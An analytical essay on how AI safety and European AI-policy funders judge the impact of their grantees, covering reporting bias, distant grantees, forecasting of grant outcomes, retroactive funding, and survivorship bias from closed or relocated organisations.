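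Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives reasons for some of its grants in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. One grant paid for a team at Apart Research, which runs short research sprints, to supply evaluation results to the EU's AI Office. The office was about to gain enforcement powers over general-purpose AI but lacked the measurements to use them, particularly for the risk of manipulation. This purpose is specific enough to check by finding out whether the office used the results. The powers took effect in August 2026, and the entry doesn't yet report an outcome. Segerie of CeSIA also lists work for the AI Office on manipulation, so a funder should ask whether the two are part of the same project before counting two successes.

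The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and others, uses a procedure called the S-Process. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), a post by the departing head of another fund, evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The procedure has distributed more than $100 million.

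Applicants to SFF receive anonymous comments and can ask one round of questions. One American policy group learned from these comments that an evaluator had mostly relied on what people in Washington said about the group. An applicant in Manila needs an evaluator who knows whom to ask there. If six evaluators each have a 10% chance of knowing, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%, and a funder would still have to choose to follow that evaluator.

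The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small grants until its managers decided to close it in 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million and averaging about $42,000 each. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The average had to pass a threshold, which at one point was 2.9. If the only manager who knew a Tokyo group gave it 5 and two who knew nothing about it gave it 0, the average would be 1.7 and the fund would reject the group, even though no manager opposed it.

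EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a seed grant of about $1 million and a full-time team. It promises quarterly public reports, the first due before the end of 2026, with figures on its grants, some assessment of impact, and an explanation of representative decisions. Confidential grants will appear only in the totals. If it keeps this promise, it will be more open than the other funders here, although explaining why it made a grant doesn't show what the grant achieved.

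Some donors rely on Giving What We Can, a charity that evaluates funds and grantmakers. It assessed the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on the fund, but Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* cautions that this conclusion doesn't carry over to the new fund, which has different managers. Similarly, the LTFF's managers didn't want to pass on its name because they saw its record as mostly the judgement of particular people. In 2026, the charity approached eight potential evaluators of work on catastrophic risks, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Only one was available and ready for assessment, and it funds nuclear weapons policy. A favourable verdict on a fund would show only that its choices were good on average, which could be true even if all of its European grants had failed.

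### Arguments for and against publishing

Publishing evaluations would save work. If Coefficient Giving interviewed ten French officials about CeSIA, every other donor could use the findings, and the officials would answer the questions only once. Applicants could see what counts as success, and people who know the country could correct mistakes. Another commenter on the audit asked Coefficient Giving to release at least its rough calculations for grants above $10 million, as these would be much better than nothing.

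The best argument against publishing is that people speak more freely in private. A referee who knows that a small team will read her comments may leave out her doubts, and in such a small field, removing her name may not hide her identity. Publication can also harm a small group more than a large one. A critical report on a group of seven in Paris could be the only independent document a new donor finds, whereas a donor looking into GovAI would find many others.

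Some projects also need secrecy. Longview Philanthropy, which also advises donors, sends them private reports on its funds and says this lets it support riskier or confidential work (*Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*). Secrecy is a good reason to withhold some reports, but a weak reason to withhold the evaluation of a public training course.

Kidd also argued that an internal investigation might be better than an outside one, because Coefficient Giving employs many of the people who understand both the research and grantmaking. A critic replied that independent analysis is almost universally preferred, and that choosing the best available grant differs from measuring what a grantee caused. Kidd then agreed that independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable, but thought such a team would be hard to hire. He would like to see an independent evaluator for AI safety but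 thought he couldn't fund one himself without a conflict of interest.

Funders could publish part of an evaluation, such as the outcome they expected, the probability they gave it, and whether it happened, while keeping references private. They could also publish after two years, when a frank judgement does less damage to a group's fundraising.

### The European AI & Society Fund

The best documented European case is the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations to support groups, mostly in digital rights and social justice, that work on how AI affects people in Europe. Its *Annual report 2025* reports 17 funding partners, 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries. Few of these organisations would count as AI safety groups, but they lobby on the same laws, and the fund has published what it asks of them.

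The European AI Fund, as it was then called, drew its earliest findings from groups that won grants in its first open call, in 2020. In a summary of their mid-term reports, it concluded that civil society organisations "have achieved tangible impact in changing legislation". The AI Act was still a draft then, so any changes to it were provisional. The summary also lists difficulties, including recruiting experts and deciding exactly what to ask policymakers for.

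The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) covers 16 of these grantees and sets out four indicators for them:

- They understand AI better and bring evidence from affected communities into political debate.
- They have the skills for policy work.
- They form coalitions with each other.
- They have useful connections with policymakers, who recognise their expertise and adopt their recommendations.

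Adoption of recommendations is the only indicator that measures an outcome in this report's sense, and it has no target number or baseline. The other indicators describe what grantees can do, which is reasonable to fund but doesn't show that any law changed.

The grantees wrote their reports in April 2023. Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act that June, and the fund compiled the synthesis afterwards, knowing the result. The synthesis lists twelve positions that grantees had advocated and Parliament had adopted. The table includes three of these, along with a claim about the Commission.

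| What the grantees reported | What anyone can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns by Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi) helped to secure a ban on facial recognition in public spaces | The vote took place, and the final law is weaker | How MEPs would have voted without the campaigns |
| The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) advocated duties for general-purpose AI | The Council had already accepted some duties in 2022 | Whether ICCL affected Parliament's stricter version |
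| Panoptykon, a Polish group, and others advocated a right to complain about an AI system | The right is in Parliament's text | Who else asked, and whether MEPs had already planned it |
| ICCL alone found technical errors in the Commission's request for AI standards, and the Commission corrected them | Successive versions of the request, and ICCL's dated letters | Whether officials would have found the errors anyway |

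The claim about technical errors is the most convincing of the four, because it concerns one narrow change and ICCL says nobody else had asked for it. An evaluator with the drafts and ICCL's correspondence could test it in a day. The claim about general-purpose AI is much weaker, because many other organisations wanted these rules and the Future of Life Institute also claims some credit for them.

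The claim on facial recognition has some outside support. According to the fund, Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led work on the Act, acknowledged at public events that the campaigns had played a role. Benifei supported the ban, so he had reason to be generous to the campaigners, but he also knew more than almost anyone about how Parliament reached its position.

Negotiations with governments then weakened several of these gains. Parliament had voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, but the final Act bans it only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The final ban on real-time facial recognition by police has exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and suspects of serious crimes. A funder relying only on information available by October 2023 would have given the campaigns too much credit.

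The synthesis acknowledges that grantees failed to get an outright ban on using harmful AI against migrants, and it credits most successes to a coalition. EDRi went further and said that without the coalition there wouldn't be "any of the achievements". This is a claim about counterfactual impact, but EDRi is one of the coalition's coordinators, and nobody seems to have tested the claim.

The fund makes the more modest claim that most of its grantees' work on AI policy would not be happening without the grants. This is plausible for the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, which had no experience in the area, but less so for EDRi, which had worked on digital policy for years and might have found the money elsewhere. In either case, the claim is about the amount of advocacy, not its effect on the law.

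The European AI & Society Fund kept similar measures in its later plans. Its *Mid-term Strategy Update* (2024) set aside €1.89 million for 18 existing grantees, listed the adoption of their recommendations as one sign of success, and promised to update the monitoring framework. Newer entries in its *Grantee Database* give amounts and plans, such as €118,800 for the consumer group ANEC to work on AI standards. *Reclaiming AI for people, society and planet*, which introduces the fund's strategy for 2026–2030, does not mention an outside evaluation. The fund has published lessons from its own grant rounds and fellowships, but there doesn't seem to be any external evaluation of its effect on legislation.

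No funder appears to have published a similar synthesis of what AI safety grantees in Japan, Korea or Southeast Asia reported, but one could exist in another language or from a funder that doesn't describe its work as AI safety. For AI Safety Asia, the main public evidence of its impact is its own figures and fundraising pitches.

### Why grantees' reports overstate their impact

A group can report only true successes and still mislead its funder, because it chooses which results to mention. Suppose a group asks for ten changes to a law, and each has a 30% chance of happening whatever the group does. On average three would happen, and there is a 97% chance that at least one would. A group with no influence would therefore almost always have a success to report. If 16 such groups each asked for ten different changes, their funder could expect 48 successes to list.

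Grantees also choose the wording of their reports. "We advocated a ban, and Parliament adopted one" contains two facts and no causal claim, but most readers will assume that the advocacy led to the ban. Phrases like "contributed to" and "helped shape" can mislead in the same way, because they are true of almost anyone who took part.

Grant renewal adds pressure to choose favourable results. In early 2026 the European AI & Society Fund renewed its support for 14 organisations with €1.8 million. Its announcement, *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*, quotes one of them praising its grants. The praise may be deserved, but an organisation that thought the fund unhelpful would be unlikely to say so there.

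The 2023 synthesis shows that the fund understood this problem when assessing its own performance. It fully anonymised grantees' comments about its procedures, which include complaints that one organisation had to cut its plans after receiving only half the money it asked for, and that some small groups found it hard to attend all the fund's events. The claims about policy impact, by contrast, appear under the organisations' names, and almost all of them are positive. Reports might be more useful if the fund asked about failures anonymously, or promised that reporting them honestly wouldn't count against renewal.

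Combining survey answers that mean different things can inflate results, as when MATS reported a single figure of 78% for publications that "possibly" or "probably" needed the programme. The table assumes, for illustration, that "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication needed the programme, that "probably" means a 75% chance, and that all the other publications would have happened anyway. It shows two ways 100 people could produce the same 78%.

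| | Mostly "possibly" | Mostly "probably" |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "possibly" | 60 | 18 |
| Answered "probably" | 18 | 60 |
| Headline figure | 78% | 78% |
| Publications that needed the programme | 28.5 | 49.5 |

The headline is far above the estimate in both cases, and the two estimates differ by 21 publications. MATS could easily publish the two answers separately. Asking alumni for a percentage would be better still, though they would still be guessing. MATS has also given more informative figures from the same survey, in which 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months.

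### Grantees the funder can't see

These biases are easier to correct when the funder and grantee are in the same city. A funder in Berkeley who doubts a local group's claim can informally ask a few people who know the group. If the group is in Seoul, the funder may know nobody who has worked with it except the referees the group suggested.

Translation adds errors. A French official who writes that a paper "a sans doute joué un rôle" means that it probably played a role, although the phrase looks like "without doubt". "Éventuellement" means "possibly", not "eventually". In Japanese, an official's promise to consider a proposal (*kentō shimasu*) is often a polite refusal. A grantee who reports that the ministry is considering its proposal may have translated correctly and still given the funder the wrong idea. Funders can ask for the original text and have someone else read it, which takes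 little work for a few key documents.

Visits help too, since an hour with officials or former staff can correct a mistaken impression from a written report. But a trip from California to Manila may cost a noticeable share of a small grant, so it is easier for the funder to rely on a video call with the director.

Distance can also cause the opposite error, in which a funder turns down good work because it can't tell that it's good. Suppose there are 100 groups near a hub and 100 far away, with 20 good ones in each set, and the funder will pay for any group with at least a 40% chance of being good. Near the hub, it asks contacts it trusts, who recommend 80% of the good groups and 20% of the others. Far away, it has only referees chosen by the applicants, who recommend 90% of the good groups and 70% of the others. A recommended group then has a 50% chance of being good near the hub but only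 about 24% far away, so the funder rejects all 20 good distant groups.

| | Near the hub | Far away |
|---|---|---|
| Good groups recommended | 16 | 18 |
| Other groups recommended | 16 | 56 |
| Chance that a recommended group is good | 50% | 24% |
| Groups funded | 32 | 0 |
| Good groups without funding | 4 | 20 |

The funder applies the same standard everywhere, but it funds none of the distant groups. If it could visit each of them for €3,000 and learn as much as it does from its contacts near the hub, it would spend €300,000 and find 16 good groups, or about €19,000 per good group found. That would be reasonable for grants of the size ML4Good received, but it would add about half to the cost of a typical LTFF grant.

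EA Funds argues that individual donors tend to hear about organisations with communications teams and established networks, so they often fund the projects that least need another donation. It offers this as a reason to give through a fund, but a fund with no contacts in a country would have the same problem there. Groups that work in another language and with little publicity suffer most.

### Whether grantmakers lack the right experience

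In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued that AI safety funders make decisions too informally. He looked up the backgrounds of the grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation and only a few who had worked at mainstream charities in other roles. Almost all the grantmakers' experience came from effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's early funding.

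He had previously helped about 30 American counties distribute money for homelessness services. Applicants there knew in advance how they would be scored, with up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance, for example, and up to eight for providing as many homes as they had promised. He complained that AI safety funders had nothing like this, so applicants couldn't tell what to aim for and funders couldn't check whether their decisions matched their values. Open Philanthropy had told his group that its counterfactual impact didn't meet a high bar, without saying how it had measured the impact or what the bar was.

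All five funders had refused him money, so he had a grievance. He also relied on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, which may leave things out. But he sent the funders his article before publishing it, and he says their corrections didn't affect the main point. He also published the refusal letters from two of them, which contain no scores or benchmarks.

One grantmaker warned the director that if funders counted meetings with politicians, groups would schedule hundreds of useless ones. He answered that funders could also score the meetings' quality, and could overrule the total if they explained why. Another grantmaker had hoped to compare projects by how much each reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses.

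The LTFF deliberately chose managers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, because it trusted their judgement of similar work. *Closing the LTFF* argues that the field needs to notice important overlooked ideas more than it needs extra hours of evaluation, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that skill. This is a good reason to have researchers judge research proposals, but it is less convincing for a proposal to influence the Japanese economy ministry, since the managers would also need to know about Japanese policy.

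I think the critic is right that written criteria would make decisions more consistent, but they wouldn't solve the baseline problem. The European AI & Society Fund has mainstream foundations on its steering committee and written indicators, and it still relies on grantees' accounts of their influence. Homelessness services are easier to score because someone can count the beds. Points for press coverage or meetings would also favour groups that work in English and in large capitals, unless the funder adjusted for this.

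Funders' experience with evaluation may be changing. Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, was previously chief research and policy officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, the nonprofit whose costing guide appears in the previous section. His background is in testing aid projects, so he will know about comparison groups, although the new fund's early-stage grants will be difficult to test with them.

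### Ways to close the information gap

A funder can give money to somebody local and let them choose the grantees. A regrantor in Tokyo could read ministry documents, meet applicants in person, and notice a good group that had never written a proposal in English. The European AI & Society Fund already does this for its foundations, few of which could assess groups in Croatia and Poland themselves. It can also afford to make small grants, such as the €80,000 over two years that the Ada Lovelace Institute received for its work in Brussels.

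In a city with one or two AI safety groups, the obvious local regrantor is likely to have a conflict of interest as a founder, friend or former employee. The funder then has to judge the regrantor from a distance, which is easier than judging ten groups but still difficult. Rules that stop regrantors from funding close colleagues would help, though in a small city they might exclude every candidate. The budget for evaluation also matters. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that uses the S-Process, charges 2% for evaluators. On $1 million of grants in Southeast Asia, that would be $20,000, barely enough for a part-time local expert.

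Commissioned evaluators avoid some of these conflicts. The director of the Center for AI Policy estimated that a professional analyst could write criteria and run one grant round in three months for about $50,000. That would be too much for one grant of $140,000 but reasonable for one review of ten European groups. The evaluator's independence still needs checking. FutureSearch, a company that sells automated forecasts, found that an AI agent had described an evaluation of the campaign group ControlAI as independent, although a note at the top of the evaluation disclosed links between its authors and ControlAI's staff.

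Registering predictions in advance would make it harder for funders to pick out the successes afterwards. Before making a grant, the funder would write down an outcome, a date, and the probability of the outcome with and without the grant. Longview says it gives donors quantitative predictions for the grants it recommends, but it isn't clear whether it does the same for proposals it rejects. It should, because rejected proposals are the only direct test of its forecasts of what happens without a grant.

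Suppose a funder estimates that each of 20 proposals has a 40% chance of success with its money and a 15% chance without it, and then funds ten. If the forecasts are right, about four of the funded projects and one or two of the others will succeed. If four of the unfunded projects succeed, the 15% was probably too low and the funder has been overestimating its impact. With a true chance of 15%, four or more would succeed only 5% of the time. The two sets of proposals don't need to be equally good for this to work, because the funder compares each set's results with the forecasts for that set.

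Registration can also lock groups into plans that stop making sense. Grantees of the European AI & Society Fund valued their freedom to change plans as the political agenda changed, and a group that had to pursue a registered clause might miss a better opportunity. Letting grantees add new outcomes later, with dates and probabilities, would keep most of the benefit of registration.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

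In summer 2026, FutureSearch tested forecasts of this kind on 18 open funding proposals. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* explains that each forecast was about whether a named outsider would respond to the project's new work by the end of 2028 with a documented action that required commitment, such as a parliamentarian signing a campaign statement or an AI company reporting that it used a group's tool. Social media attention didn't count. FutureSearch made a forecast for three donation sizes per proposal, and all 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. One of the sizes was zero, which is the baseline and allows for other funders stepping in.

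The most relevant proposal came from the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways for developers to prove how they trained a model. The question was whether one recognised body would use, test or formally cite its results.

| Donation | Probability of uptake |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| $250,000 | 16% |
| $2.47 million (the full request) | 27% |

The first $250,000 would therefore buy five percentage points, at $50,000 each. The remaining $2.22 million would buy another eleven, at about $202,000 each. A donor could use that difference to decide how much to give, provided the forecasts are accurate.

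FutureSearch also gave the same question to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, which estimated a 28% chance with no donation. This was 17 points above FutureSearch's own estimate, more than the 16 points that FutureSearch expected the full $2.47 million to add. The agent had found two facts that FutureSearch's system missed. The lab's chief executive sits on the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act, and the rules for general-purpose AI had just become enforceable, which gave officials a reason to want such tools.

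Claude Code made the opposite mistake with ControlAI, which aimed to have 250 parliamentarians supporting its public statements. It accepted the group's own count of supporters and estimated a 55% chance of reaching the target without a donation. FutureSearch counted only individually listed, sitting members and estimated 39%. In this small test, FutureSearch's system missed evidence of one group's connections, and Claude Code relied on another group's account of itself. Human funders can make both errors when they assess groups from a distance.

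FutureSearch's claim that its system beats other AI agents comes from its own tests, and these forecasts can't be scored until the end of 2028. It didn't contact the applicants, and it warns that red flags that barely affect the forecast get little attention. It also sells the tool, and the field's largest funders may have an interest in its success, since Open Philanthropy once gave it $356,000 to automate writing forecasting questions. None of the 18 proposals appears to come from an Asian organisation. Forecasts for Asian organisations might be worse, because the software would probably find fewer public pages about them.

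### Paying after the results

Retroactive funding pays a group after it has achieved something. Funders do not have to predict success, and a group whose success went unnoticed can present its evidence. But a small group has to pay salaries every month, so it would need an investor to cover its costs in return for part of the payment. That investor would face the same information problem as the original funder, although a local investor might know more.

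The payments would also have to be large. The €300,000 campaign in the previous section had a 5% chance of securing a clause, so it would need a reward of at least €6 million to break even on average. The funder would still have to decide whether the clause would have passed without the group. If it paid whenever a clause passed, groups would do best to campaign for clauses that were already likely to pass. Retroactive funding is probably more useful for products such as software and textbooks, because a funder can find the users and ask what they would have used instead.

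### Depending on one American funder

Relying on a single funder can also limit what a European group can do. Talos Network has historically received most of its budget from Coefficient Giving. Talos says that government bodies and think-tanks can be sensitive about who pays their visiting fellows, and that some have legal or internal rules against accepting people paid entirely by one American donor. It says this is probably the main obstacle to offering new kinds of placement, and it wanted €200,000 from other donors, enough for ten junior placements in European government institutions.

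If Talos is right, its funding source has an effect that its placement figures don't show. A fellow who couldn't go to a ministry might go to a think-tank, and either placement would count as a success. A funder comparing Talos with a programme that had European money might conclude that Talos was worse at reaching governments, even though the funder was part of the reason.

The evidence that institutions turn down fellows because of where their funding comes from is Talos's own account in a fundraising appeal, which does not give the number of refused placements. Talos lists the question among its uncertainties and says early evidence suggests that the source of money matters, though not for every role. An evaluator could ask the institutions how many fellows they had turned down for this reason. Talos also expected to raise about 80% of its 2026 budget from previous donors, so the new money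 would help with particular placements but would not make Talos independent of those donors.

Dependence on one funder also makes evaluation harder, because that funder's opinion may be the only informed one. If Coefficient Giving stopped supporting Talos, other donors wouldn't know whether it had found poor results or changed its priorities. They might assume the results were poor, and Talos could lose several grants because of one decision that outsiders couldn't examine.

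Pooled European money might reduce both problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which has also hosted Talos fellows, says that its grant from the European AI & Society Fund is structured to protect its independence. Even that fund has American partners, including the MacArthur Foundation, but no single donor provides all the money. However, the fund's grants are small. The institute's €80,000 comes to €40,000 a year, less than SaferAI offers its head of policy. The fund exists to defend fundamental rights and challenge the power of technology companies, so a safety group would have to persuade it that preventing catastrophes fits that mission.

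## Organisations that closed or moved away

Most of what funders and grantees publish is about groups that still exist, which can lead to survivorship bias, the error of judging all the groups that ever started by the ones that lasted. In a hypothetical example, 20 groups start outside the main hubs, 8 survive, and 5 of those 8 have a documented success, such as a clause in a law. The success rate among survivors is 63%, but if the 12 closed groups had no successes, the rate among all 20 is 25%. A funder considering a new group in Seoul needs the rate among all groups that started, because nobody knows yet whether the new group will last.

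Relocation distorts the record in the opposite direction. If two of the five successful groups move to London or the Bay Area, directories will list them there, and the success rate among surviving groups outside the hubs falls to 3 of 6.

| Groups counted | Number | With a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, wherever they are now | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Survivors still outside the hubs | 6 | 3 | 50% |
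| All 20, if no closed group had a success | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All 20, if every closed group had one | 20 | 17 | 85% |

An evaluator can remove the relocation bias by counting each group where it started and crediting that place with its successes before the move. Survivorship bias is harder to remove, because someone has to find out what the 12 closed groups did.

### Groups that closed

AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, is probably the best-documented closure outside the hubs. It offered newcomers a newsletter, free health coaching and an online discussion space. It also provided fiscal sponsorship, which means holding grant money for projects that have no legal entity of their own. The EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* dates the shutdown to July 2023 and lists $425,000 in funding by July 2022, made up of $200,000 each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future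 Fund, and $25,000 from EA Funds. The Future Fund's money came from the crypto exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022.

The founder of AI Safety Support announced an "indefinite pause" and said that money was only part of the reason. One commenter replied that, as far as they knew, money was the whole reason. When asked, the founder confirmed both burnout and a lack of funds, and explained that the organisation had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to decide on its application. A private donor who could have paid for a year had held back, assuming from the fund's delay that its managers had concerns. A few days after the announcement, the founder learned that the fund was short of money. The fund would already have rejected an application below its usual bar.

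The LTFF had made no decision about this group, and the donor was guessing at the fund's opinion. From outside, though, the closure looks like two funders deciding that the group wasn't worth supporting. Evaluators should therefore ask founders why they closed, and ask again if the first answer is vague.

In January 2023 the EA Infrastructure Fund paid $5,900 for 16 days of consulting to help AI Safety Support evaluate its own impact, according to Longterm Wiki's *16 days of research consulting services to help AI Safety Support (AISS)*. The results may be unused evidence, and a funder reviewing closures should ask for them, since few closed groups will have had an evaluation while they were still running.

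Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning researchers to work on safety, is harder to tie to a location because it worked mostly through one-to-one calls. It spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. Only 52% gave feedback, and Arkose reported that 78% of those said the first call had accelerated their involvement, so the share among everyone it spoke to could be between 41% and 89%. Arkose closed after applying to all the major funders in its area, most of which gave little or no explanation for their decisions. It guessed that funders worried about putting senior researchers off the subject.

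Both organisations announced their closures in English on a forum that funders read. A group in Korea or Poland that stopped meeting might leave only an old website.

### Groups that moved

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies how AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, began as the Foundational Research Institute. Its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, originally coordinated the effective altruism community in the German-speaking countries. The foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) announced the new name and said the team had moved to London to attract and keep staff and to work with researchers there and in Oxford. A search of today's directories for German or Swiss organisations would miss it.

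The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative changed its name to Pivotal Research and held its fourth summer fellowship in London in 2024. Only the fellowship moved. The organisers' main reason was that few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. They had also found that fellowships outside the hubs do little to build a new hub, because they are seasonal and can't keep people there afterwards. This is useful evidence about non-hub programmes in general, from people who had run one for years.

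A commenter on the announcement pointed out that London already had similar programmes, while mainland Europe had few. The move could therefore improve the fellows' careers while reducing the fellowship's counterfactual impact, because a candidate whom Pivotal turned down in London would have other places to apply. The organisers largely agreed with the commenter's pros and cons. They expected most mentoring to happen online in either country, so access to mentors wasn't the deciding factor.

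The two organisations moved for staff and contacts, which successful and struggling groups both need, rather than because they had already succeeded. The example of 3 out of 6 is based on the assumption that only successful groups leave, and two cases are too few to show how common that is.

A change of name can also look like a closure. CeSIA began at EffiSciences. An evaluator who followed EffiSciences and found that its AI work had stopped would record a closure, although the group had grown under its new name.

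### AI Safety Camp's funding crisis

In early 2024 the organisers of AI Safety Camp, the online programme whose results Arb Research assessed, announced that the ninth camp might be the last. They were running it without funds, for 130 participants on 26 projects, and had no savings left to run another. One donor had given €5,000. Five others had offered $7,000 through Manifund, but would get their money back unless the total reached $28,000.

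The crisis is unusually well documented because people argued about the camp in public, including one of the funders who had turned it down. Oliver Habryka had assessed an application for the LTFF, probably for the 2023 camp. He judged the people leading the projects rather than the camp's history, and was unexcited by almost all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. He was still happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps, but expected much less from those after 2021.

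The €5,000 came from a former participant who worked at Apollo Research. They thought there was a good chance they would never have become a safety researcher without the camp, and believed that four of the six people on their team had attended one. The donor's account doesn't contradict Habryka, because it is about the older camps. Arb's publication figures also came from the fourth to sixth camps, so they are weak evidence about the ninth.

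A critic judging the recent camps by their papers found only two from 2022 or later on the organisers' list. Someone replied that the list had just eight papers since 2018, so the rate hadn't clearly fallen. One of the organisers added that the list left out everything alumni had published after their projects. She also reported that one participant in the previous camp regretted joining.

The tenth AI Safety Camp went ahead, but in December its organisers were still asking for money for the next month's stipends and for salaries to run an eleventh. If the tenth had not been funded, the same alumni and papers would now be the record of a closed organisation. The critic had put the chance that funders had a good reason for refusing at more than 30%. But another commenter, who had decided differently about the camp from the €5,000 donor, gave little weight to whether a project gets funding,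 because the field has so few funders. When two or three people decide who gets money, an organisation's survival depends partly on their taste.

### What closures can show

A closed organisation may have achieved a lot. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which did some of the earliest research on existential risk from AI, closed in April 2024 after nearly two decades. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024) quotes the institute's explanation that its university faculty had frozen hiring and fundraising in 2020 and then decided not to renew the remaining contracts. GovAI began inside the institute and became independent in 2021, so the institute deserves some of the credit for GovAI's work since then.

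Closures also come closest to showing the baseline directly, because the group is gone and others can respond. An evaluator can list what a closed group used to do and check who does it now. After AI Safety Support closed, the discussion space stayed open, a volunteer group called AI Safety Quest was taking on several of its other duties, and the founder started Ashgro, which offers fiscal sponsorship. One commenter had hoped that the charity would eventually sponsor a UK work visa, and said its absence might affect a decision to move there.

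The services that continued are partly the charity's legacy, since Ashgro is the same founder's work and the discussion space existed because the charity had run it. A replacement counts as displacement only if it owes nothing to the closed group. If strangers had replaced every service within months, the charity's impact would have been small.

Claims about a closed organisation's legacy should be tested like any other claim of impact. Any closed organisation can say that it introduced an idea that others later took up, and its former staff have the same motives as a current grantee for believing it.

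### Building an unbiased record

Researchers can build a record from a founding cohort, which is a list of every group that started in the same period, whatever happened to it later.

1. List every group that received its first grant in a given year, and note where it was at the time. Check earlier years and earlier names, because a group that is new to one funder may have had money from another.
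2. Follow each group to the present and record whether it is active, dormant, renamed, merged, moved or closed.
3. Collect the outcomes from a fixed period, such as the first three years after the grant. Survivors would otherwise look better simply because they had more time. Somebody else then removes the names and current status before an assessor rates the outcomes.
4. Estimate how many groups are missing from every list.

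The first step is feasible now because several funders publish dated grants. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grantees who received a total of $875,150. Many of these grants went to individuals, so the evaluator has to pick out the organisations. First grants will also become harder to recognise in 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's managers will distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining balance mainly through Lightcone Commons, so one funder's money will appear in another's records.

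Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried something close to the second and third steps. He briefly searched the web and two forums for information on 23 grants, at least two years after the fund made them.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
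| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met expectations. The outcomes of another six, which received 36% of the money, are unknown. If those six also met expectations, the share would be 74%. Sempere first took a lack of visible results as a sign of failure, but changed his mind after following up some cases and finding work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

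One of the 23 was a community centre in Moscow whose website was in Russian. Sempere had to write to its organiser, who said that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020 and that it had since moved online, with 100 to 120 registrations a week. Studying a full cohort of non-hub groups would require many such emails, in several languages.

He kept his verdicts on individual grantees private, because most had taken reasonable risks and a mistaken public judgement could hurt them. Evaluators of groups that have closed could do the same and publish only totals, although in a country with six groups the totals might still identify people.

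Other public data help less with the second step. Rice's *AI Watch*, a database last updated in June 2024, covers 155 organisations and 9,061 positions. It has no end date for 6,172 of the positions (68%), so users can't tell whether those people are still in post or left without anyone recording it. A legal register can also mislead. AI Safety Support's charity continued to support other projects after its own work stopped, so anyone relying on the register alone would have counted it as still operating. Directories are more useful if they keep listing organisations that have closed. *Map of AI Safety v2* announced a version of a popular map of the field that includes a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. Archived copies of the older version can show which projects disappeared before the graveyard existed.

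### Groups on no list

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, also works with lists of organisations. If one list has $n_1$ groups, another has $n_2$, and $m$ groups are on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

With 25 groups in funders' databases, 25 in an archived directory and 17 in both, the total is about 37. The two lists contain 33 different groups, so about four are missing from both.

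The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a group more likely to be on the other. That is false here, because well-connected groups that publish in English tend to be on both. The same figures would arise if there were 50 groups, 25 well connected with an 80% chance of being on each list, and 25 poorly connected with a 20% chance. The lists would then share 16 well-connected groups and one poorly connected group. The number missing would be 17, not four, and most of them would be poorly connected groups, which an evaluator of non-hub organisations most needs to find.

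Estimating the two kinds separately gives the right answer, since $20 \times 20/16 = 25$ and $5 \times 5/1 = 25$. But the second estimate relies on a single shared group, which is too few, and would have been about 13 if two groups had happened to be on both lists. A third list from a different kind of source would help, such as the speakers at Japanese or Korean AI safety events. Using two versions of the same directory wouldn't help, because the second probably copies the first. The map behind *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, for example, draws on a public spreadsheet that anyone compiling another list could have used.

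### Whether hub organisations close as often

Knowing that 12 of 20 non-hub groups had closed would tell us little about the effect of location without the closure rate for hub groups. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison. The Future of Humanity Institute closed even though it was an established English-speaking centre an hour from London. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley still exists, but it has largely replaced its original technical research with policy work and public outreach, a change that a count of closures would miss.

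Hub groups might close less often because they can meet funders in person and find replacement staff. But they might instead close more readily, since a founder in San Francisco can get a well-paid safety job within weeks, while one in Manila may keep a struggling group going because no similar jobs are available. A lower closure rate outside the hubs could therefore mean that people there have fewer alternatives.

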